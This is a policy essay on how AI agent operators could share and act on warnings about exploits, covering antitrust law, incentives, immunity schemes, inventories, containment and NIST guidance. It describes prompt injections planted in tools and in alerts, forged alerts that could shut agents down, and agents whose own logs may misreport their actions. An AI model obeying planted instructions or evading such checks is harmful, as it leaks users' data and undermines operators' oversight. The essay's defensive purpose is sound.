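A company that reports an incident helps its competitors avoid a loss it has already suffered, and their sales staff may use the news against it. An exchange can make this fairer by sending warnings only to members that report their own incidents. In the example of the 50 operators, a company expelled for hiding an incident would lose $20,000 each time it missed a warning, so 15 missed warnings would cost it as much as reporting. But the other members would first have to discover the hidden incident. The restriction also leaves outsiders unprotected, and their compromised agents could keep spreading the exploit to members. An exchange could avoid this by publishing a short alert for everyone and reserving the detailed analysis for members.

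Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices. Telling a competitor the name of a malicious package is very unlikely to violate that law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and the 2015 law added an exemption.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust law still discourages AI developers from working together on security. The exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written for conventional cyberattacks, and in late 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion, but this often takes months. According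 to the article, in-house lawyers do not think the law is clear enough to let engineers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. An exploit whose spread doubles every six hours would double 28 times during even one week of legal review.

The article's best evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from a competitor's model. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Some of the article's other evidence comes from off-the-record remarks by employees of AI companies. The article also recommends a bill that its writers helped develop.

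OpenAI disagrees that the law needs to change. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This suggests that large developers can cooperate on at least some safety matters under existing law. A start-up with one lawyer might be more cautious. But antitrust concerns cannot explain much of operators' silence, since many operators exposed to the same exploit do not compete with each other. The bank, the travel agency and the hospital that used Larkfield's server could have warned each other without worrying about antitrust law.

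### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, the bill would protect organisations that share information in good faith to deal with certain AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models. Google and Health-ISAC, the information sharing center for healthcare, support the bill. An amendment by Representative Bob Latta, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, applies similar protection to "non-Federal entities", which would include operators as well as developers.

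The bill may not cover an ordinary agent exploit, however. Just Security lists six categories of covered risk:

- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI;
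- AI that improves itself in a way that poses one of these risks; and
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that poses one of these risks or is directed by one of the four countries.

A hidden instruction that leaks calendars would probably qualify as a covered risk only if one of those governments was behind it, and the first victim will rarely know who was. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. If its lawyers had to settle these questions before it sent a warning, the exemption would save little time.

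The main objection is that companies could use an antitrust exemption to restrict competition. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the bill's sponsors, says that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. Companies would also have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration was hostile to a much broader exemption, which AI companies had sought so they could slow development together. The concern about competition is weak for exploit warnings, because they help competitors stay in business. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by protecting warnings about any agent exploit and dealing with joint delays separately.

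The government could also use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president start a voluntary agreement among competitors that protects them from antitrust claims. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive option would achieve the same goal. This process would be far too slow for a single warning, but one approved agreement might cover a permanent exchange. The second Trump administration has used section 708 for munitions and nuclear energy.

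### Legal risk to outside researchers

Outsiders found many of the flaws described in earlier sections, including the one at Cline. These outsiders face a legal risk that an operator reporting its own incident does not. Longpre and Appel point out that developers' terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers may need to test an agent. With little legal protection and no good system for reporting, many researchers tell nobody about the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several are affected.

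Longpre and Appel want developers to publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke those rules. They also recommend letting researchers answer a developer's questions anonymously. An attacker who gets caught might claim to be a researcher, but clear rules would make the claim easier to check. For example, the rules could require researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop if they reach anyone else's data.

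A developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers does not bind anyone else. A researcher who tests a bank's agent may need permission from the bank, the agent's developer and the company that hosts its tools. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue them.

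### Paying for reports and penalising silence

Legal protection and confidentiality can reduce the cost of reporting, but even if reporting were free, a company would gain nothing by warning others. A bounty could change this. Most bounties pay outsiders for finding flaws, and Longpre and Appel note that bounties often cover only security flaws, but a CERT could also pay operators that report attacks on their own agents. If each of the 49 other operators in the example contributed $7,000, the one that reported the exploit would receive $343,000 and come out $43,000 ahead. Each of the others would still be $13,000 better off.

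A CERT that paid companies for incident reports would have to collect the money in advance through membership fees, because operators would have little reason to contribute once the warning was public. It would also need to reproduce each exploit before paying, or companies might exaggerate or invent incidents. A bounty that is too large could reward carelessness, since a company might earn more from reporting an attack than it would have spent preventing it.

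Insurers could require reports as a condition of paying claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and pool what they learn in a shared database. Insurers have a strong interest in exploits that affect many customers at once, especially because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Medicine has a precedent in the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled malpractice data into advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. The lead author of the 2026 paper works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger insurance market.

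A report written to settle a claim could arrive months after the attack. Insurers could avoid this delay by making cover depend on early notice to a CERT, with the full report to follow. A company might still hide a small incident to avoid a higher premium. Trout and colleagues also describe an insurance industry that is not ready for agents. Most of the risk falls under older policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. A notice condition would give operators without cover no reason to report.

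Penalties work only if companies expect to be caught. Suppose outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents. A fine for hiding the exploit would then have to exceed $1.5 million to outweigh the $300,000 cost of reporting. Fines could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that keeps few logs has less to report. A law could counter this by requiring logs and by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The table compares some of these measures for the operator that discovered the exploit:

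| Measure | Result if it reports | Average result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $300,000 | $0 |
| Legal protection halves the cost | Loses $150,000 | $0 |
| The other 49 operators contribute $7,000 each | Gains $43,000 | $0 |
| Legal protection halves the cost and the others contribute $3,500 each | Gains $21,500 | $0 |
| $2 million fine with a one in five chance of discovery | Loses $300,000 | Loses $400,000 |

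All these amounts are invented, and the real cost of reporting an agent exploit is unknown, but the comparison suggests that measures work better together. For example, halving the cost of reporting would halve the bounty or fine needed to make a report worthwhile.

### NASA's limited immunity

Pilots have a personal reason to report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The FAA can still record the violation. The pilot qualifies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

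NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions before they remove the pilot's name from the report. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, date-stamped as proof that the pilot filed the report. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA can alert the people able to fix it without naming the pilot. A CERT for agents would need a similar but faster process.

This combination gives pilots confidentiality and also makes them better off reporting their mistakes. SAFE offers its members no such immunity and relies instead on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", although agreeing with a draft is much easier than reporting a real incident.

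NASA's terms would suit companies less well than they suit pilots. An FAA penalty can end a pilot's career, so immunity from it is valuable. A company also has to worry about customers, investors and courts, and the FAA's promise binds none of them. An operator with thousands of agents could easily have more than one violation in five years. It is also harder to decide whether a company's violation was inadvertent. The agent's action may have surprised everyone, but a manager may have chosen to save money by removing the approval step that would have stopped it. Because NASA's immunity does not cover accidents, a similar promise to operators would be most useful for near misses, which mandatory reporting laws often leave out.

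The FAA has a separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and other companies. A company can usually avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix. This is a better model for operators because it makes leniency depend on fixing the problem. It would be harder to arrange for AI agents, since a data protection authority, a banking regulator and several state attorneys general might all have jurisdiction over one leak, and each would have to agree to be lenient.

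A reporting system could also accept reports from individual engineers, who may notice a near miss that their employer would prefer to ignore. They would need protection from their employer as well as from regulators, and sending logs might breach a confidentiality agreement. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's and run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

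### US protections in late 2026

US companies lost one confidential forum for discussing threats with officials in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The council that replaced it does not offer the same liability protection. Companies can still meet officials there, but lawyers have more reason to limit what the companies say about an attack that is not yet public.

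The 2015 law may also lapse again. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November with the first of several temporary extensions. The latest, in a stopgap funding bill, lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep the renewal in the final bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee,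 wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

The Banks–Schiff exemption may depend on the same defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that Congress could release the final text within days. Neither the exemption nor the renewal of the 2015 law was certain at that point.

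If the 2015 law expired again on 11 December, a company that found a malicious package the next day could still warn others, and most such warnings would probably be legal. But the law would no longer protect the company if somebody sued over one, so its lawyers might want to review each warning before it went out.

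## Acting on a warning from another operator

Even after the sender's lawyers approve a warning, someone at the receiving organization must act on it. In May 2026 CISA, which sends out many such warnings, missed one about its own security after a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found keys to the agency's cloud systems in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine emails went unanswered and that CISA learned of the leak on 15 May only because a reporter asked about it. The agency then lost more time writing a plan for this kind of incident, because it had none, and replacing the keys took longer than it expected.

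An operator warned about an agent exploit could respond too slowly or leave the warning in a customer support queue. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge vulnerability reports within two or three business days and to keep them out of the customer support queue. That is too slow for an exploit whose reach doubles every six hours, so urgent alerts need an address that someone watches at night and at weekends.

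### What to prepare

The most useful preparation is an inventory, because an operator that doesn't know which tools its agents use can't tell whether a warning applies to it. Suppose the US bank in the Larkfield example keeps one. Its entry for the exposed agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Branch operations, with an on-call number |
| Agent and model | Exact version of each, and the developers' security contacts |
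| Tools and skills | Larkfield Calendar 4.2.1, an email search tool |
| Credentials | One key, issued by the calendar host and used by nothing else |
| Permissions | Can read and share calendars without approval |
| Connected agents | The scheduling agent |
| Off switch | Remove the agent's access to calendars; last tested in January |

Pustozerova and colleagues would add the agent's memory, code and supply-chain dependencies. Agents can pick up new tools as they run, so a list that staff update by hand will soon be wrong. The operator should therefore check it against the agents' logs.

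Giving each agent its own credentials also helps in an emergency, because staff can cut off one agent without stopping others. Separate identities and limited credentials were among the most common requests in filings to NIST on securing agents (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). Many organisations are probably not this well prepared. In its report on a 2025 round table in Athens, The Future Society (2026) concludes that companies document their AI systems inadequately and that the capacity to respond to incidents exists only in theory.

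### The first day

If the bank receives the Larkfield alert at noon on Thursday 4 March, its staff first confirm that it is genuine by checking its digital signature or ringing a number they already hold for the sender, not one given in the alert. They can also check whether Larkfield has published the same advice. This should take a few minutes, and they can start on low-risk, reversible steps before they finish, such as turning off calendar sharing for an hour. That does little harm if the alert is a hoax, but installing a "repaired" version from an unverified alert could let an attacker in.

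Next they search the inventory for Larkfield Calendar 4.2.1. This also takes minutes if the inventory is good. Otherwise, somebody has to ask every department. The bank should also ask about this version at any supplier whose agents might contain Larkfield's server, as the travel agency's booking agent does. If the alert explains how the exploit works, the bank can run a harmless test. AIUC's founders give this in SC Media as one reason to share more than the bare fact of a compromise. The bank should remove the bad version even if the exploit fails in the test.

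Once staff have saved the evidence and contained the agent, they look for past compromise. They search the agent's logs and memory for the name and date in the alert, "Larkfield Sync" and 3 March, then compare the results with records from the calendar host and the service that manages the bank's accounts. The agent cannot alter those outside records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, recommends verifying the agent's own account of its actions. Clocks on different systems can differ, so the search should begin some hours before the first known attack.

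Agent logs are too long for people to search by reading. Lebanon24 reports that, in research by the security vendor BeyondTrust, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests. The operator must also have kept its logs long enough. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened. An operator that kept logs for 30 days would no longer have had any from the day of the breach. Keeping logs longer takes more storage and leaves more private data for an intruder to steal.

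Finally, the bank tells the sender whether it was exposed, whether it found a compromise and whether the advice worked. If its agent had shared calendars, the bank also warns the people whose meetings leaked and checks the scheduling agent. A negative reply is useful too, because a firm that ran version 4.2.0 without trouble helps confirm that the version is clean. CISA estimates that its incident form takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the agency revised the form so that victims would describe attacks in the same terms, which makes it easier to connect their reports and warn other targets.

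### Containing an exploit without a patch

For an ordinary computer infection, staff can often disconnect the machine. That may not be enough for an agent, which can keep acting through any outside service that still accepts its credentials. The operator has to cut off the agent's access to those services as well. It has several ways to do this, each with its own cost:

| Measure | Cost | What it can miss |
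|---|---|---|
| Disable the tool or skill | Staff do its work by hand | Instructions already saved in the agent's memory |
| Revoke and replace credentials | Anything else that uses them stops until it gets new ones | Data the attacker has already taken |
| Narrow permissions | Some tasks fail or need a person to finish them | Harm the agent can do with the permissions it keeps |
| Block indicators | Little, unless one matches something legitimate | Reworded text and new addresses |
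| Require human approval | Staff time and slower work | Harmful actions that a busy reviewer approves |
| Shut the agent down | All the agent's work, including half-finished tasks | Other agents it has already compromised |

In the Larkfield case, the bank would disable version 4.2.1, delete the false contact and remove the agent's right to share calendars. This would cause some inconvenience for a day. Shutting down the agent would be safer, but it could leave meetings half-booked. Stopping a payment agent after it sends money but before it records the transfer could cause another incident.

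Revoking credentials is slow when someone else issued them. In October 2026 the makers of the coding agent OpenCode told some users that keys to their accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had leaked. Lebanon24 reports that some found unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 from a single night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and it needed a request from the account holder, who might not know about the leak. After cancelling a key, staff should try to use it to confirm that it no longer works. Cline deleted the wrong credential, and eight days later an attacker used the one it had meant to delete.

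Requiring human approval for every command takes a lot of time. BeyondTrust's figures work out to nearly ten commands per request, so an employee who made 50 requests a day would have to approve almost 500 commands. At ten seconds each, that would take about 80 minutes. It is more practical to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and sharing data outside the company.

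An operator can't make a hosted model less likely to follow planted instructions. Only the model's developer can retrain it, screen the text that all customers send, or produce the records kept on the developer's own machines. The tool's supplier has to repair it, and a registry has to withdraw it. The operator might switch to another model in the meantime, since the Larkfield exploit failed in all 20 runs on a second model. But the operator would have to retest every task the agent does, and 20 runs are too few to prove the second model safe.

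Before restarting the agent, staff need to know that their defences work. The US government's October 2026 guidance on agent incidents, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends checking the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms first. The guidance is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which the agent acts without instructions from its operator or an attacker, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection doesn't count. An operator like the bank can still use the practices, but they don't cover how to respond to another operator's warning.

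### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

NIST has begun to work on the wider problem. On 14 May 2026 it brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere to discuss how to manage AI incidents, and on 2 November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes its scope as attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.)

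Participants found weaknesses at almost every stage of a response. According to ExecutiveGov, they warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may not detect a prompt injection, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same conditions can produce different results. They wanted incidents contained by withdrawing the agent's permissions. They also said that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the records an operator needs, and they recommended contracts that give customers the right to be notified, to audit the supplier and to obtain evidence. Without a right to be notified, the travel agency might never hear about Larkfield.

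MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's conclusion that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, argues instead that responding to AI incidents involves the same planning cycle with new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argues that the old procedure still applies, but that agents worsen one weak point in each stage. All three sources give similar practical advice, which is to list the agents, find the logs in advance and rehearse. None of this is based on measurements, and several of the speakers' employers sell security services.

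NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, which was last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). One part of the update would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans new work on logging, information sharing and the containment of agents, but has set no deadlines.

### Evidence that warnings work

Nobody has run an experiment on warning the operators of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from researchers who warned the owners of vulnerable internet servers and measured how many fixed the problem.

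Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. It became public in April 2014 and got heavy press coverage, but many servers were still vulnerable three weeks later. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues looked up the contacts for about 150,000 of them, split the contacts randomly into two groups, and emailed one group immediately and the other later. Before the second group was emailed, the patching rate was 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the second. The emails therefore increased patching by 47%, although most recipients had still not acted.

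*You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), by Frank Li, Durumeric and others, tested what kind of warning works best. The researchers had found exposed industrial control systems, gaps in firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail, whether the message linked to a website and whether it was translated, and compared the results with those for owners they had not contacted. A detailed email sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, leading about another 11% of contacts to fix something. Warnings sent through national CERTs were less effective. Most recipients did nothing, many repairs were incomplete and reminders did not help.

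Warnings may work better when the recipient already has a relationship with the sender. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), also led by Li, examined 760,935 cases in which Google detected a hijacked website. When Google contacted the site's owner directly, a clean-up was over 50% more likely and the infection was at least 62% shorter. The study was not a randomised trial, and owners who had registered with Google beforehand may have been more careful. In one sample, more than 12% of owners were attacked again within 30 days, which is a good reason to look for how the attacker got in.

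Direct, detailed messages are probably valuable for warning about agent exploits too, but many operators will probably ignore them. If 39.5% of operators protected their agents, an exploit that had been doubling every six hours would still double about every ten. An exchange that relays warnings through a national CERT should also expect them to be less effective, unless the CERT knows its recipients well.

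The experiments were also easier in other ways than responding to an agent exploit would be. The researchers could scan the internet to see which servers had the flaw, but nobody can scan for every agent that has read a web page. Heartbleed's victims could install a patch, whereas an agent's operator may have to give up a useful feature. The experiments also measured repairs over days and weeks. On the other hand, operators that join an exchange have asked for warnings, unlike the recipients in the experiments, and their software could act on an alert before anyone opened it.

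### When to shut down automatically

Suppose an operator receives 200 alerts a month, of which four are relevant, meaning they concern a real exploit that works on its agents. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, so the operator wants software to shut down the affected agents in the most urgent cases. An automatic shutdown in response to a relevant alert avoids the loss L that the exploit would cause while the alert waited for a person. If the alert is not relevant, the needless shutdown costs C. An automatic shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is relevant exceeds C / (C + L).

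If L is $60,000 and C is $2,000, the threshold is about 3.2%. Only 2% of all alerts are relevant, so shutting down for every alert would lose money. The operator can improve the odds by acting only on alerts that match a product and version in its inventory. Suppose this filter catches three of the four relevant alerts, missing one because the tool is hidden inside another company's agent, and lets through 20 irrelevant ones. Suppose also that a stricter rule, which adds the requirement that a second party has confirmed the exploit, catches two relevant alerts and lets through two irrelevant ones.

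| Rule for automatic shutdown | Relevant alerts caught | Needless shutdowns | Monthly result at $2,000 per needless shutdown | Monthly result at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 4 | 196 | Loses $152,000 | Loses $3,680,000 |
| Matches the inventory | 3 | 20 | Gains $140,000 | Loses $220,000 |
| Matches and has confirmation | 2 | 2 | Gains $116,000 | Gains $80,000 |

The amounts are invented, but they show why one rule won't suit every agent. For a calendar agent that costs little to stop, waiting for confirmation would be too cautious. For an agent that handles payments, where a needless shutdown might cost $20,000, only the strictest rule makes financial sense. A faster exploit raises L and favours acting sooner. Finding the hidden tool would be worth up to another $60,000 a month, which helps to justify paying for a better inventory.

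A smaller response changes the result more than a better filter does. If the software disabled only the tool named in the alert, at a cost of $200, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. Acting on every alert would then gain about $200,000 a month, even with 98% of the alerts irrelevant. Operators can let software make small, reversible changes freely and reserve full shutdowns for alerts with better evidence. Staff should still review the alerts that the software ignored, because one or two of them are real in this example.

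### Attacks through the alerts

These calculations assume that false alarms are honest mistakes, but an attacker could forge an alert about a healthy tool and shut down thousands of agents at once. A genuine sender can also cause damage on this scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

An alert, like a registry entry, can carry a prompt injection. This is especially dangerous if the agent that reads the alert can also change the operator's security settings. Even an honest sender can pass on an injection, because the alert may quote the planted text it warns about.

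The best protection is to keep language models out of the automatic handling of alerts. Ordinary software can read an alert with fixed fields: the sender, a serial number, the times of issue and expiry, the product, the affected versions and an action from a short list. It rejects an alert if the product isn't in the inventory or the action isn't on the list. Any free text goes to a person. If staff want a model to summarise that text, they should use one with no tools and no access to anything else. Suppliers already have a machine-readable format, the Common Security Advisory Framework, which CISA and its allies recommended in their July guidance.

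Digital signatures let recipients detect most forgeries. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the alert, and recipients check the code with a matching public key that they obtained in advance. If anyone changes a single character, the check fails. The serial number and expiry time help recipients reject an old alert that an attacker sends again, since its signature would still be valid. Without them, an attacker who sent Larkfield's alert again a year later might get operators to go back to version 4.2.0 after researchers had found a flaw in it.

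A signature links an alert to the sender's key but doesn't prove that the alert is true. The sender may be wrong, or a thief may have stolen the key, as happened with Cline's publishing credentials. An operator could therefore require signatures from two independent organisations before a full shutdown, and limit how many agents one alert can stop until a person approves more. Both safeguards slow the response to a fast exploit, so the operator could require only one signature to disable a single tool.

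Operators can test all this by practising together. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, and participants in the NIST workshop suggested exercises built around agent failures. In a joint exercise, a CERT might send a signed test alert to 30 operators at an unexpected hour, then measure how long each takes to acknowledge it, find the affected agents and disable the tool. It could also send a forged alert to see who acts on it, and an alert containing a harmless hidden instruction to see whether any agent follows it. Such an exercise would probably have revealed CISA's unclear reporting channels and missing plan before its keys leaked. It would also produce the first measurements of how quickly agent operators respond to a warning.
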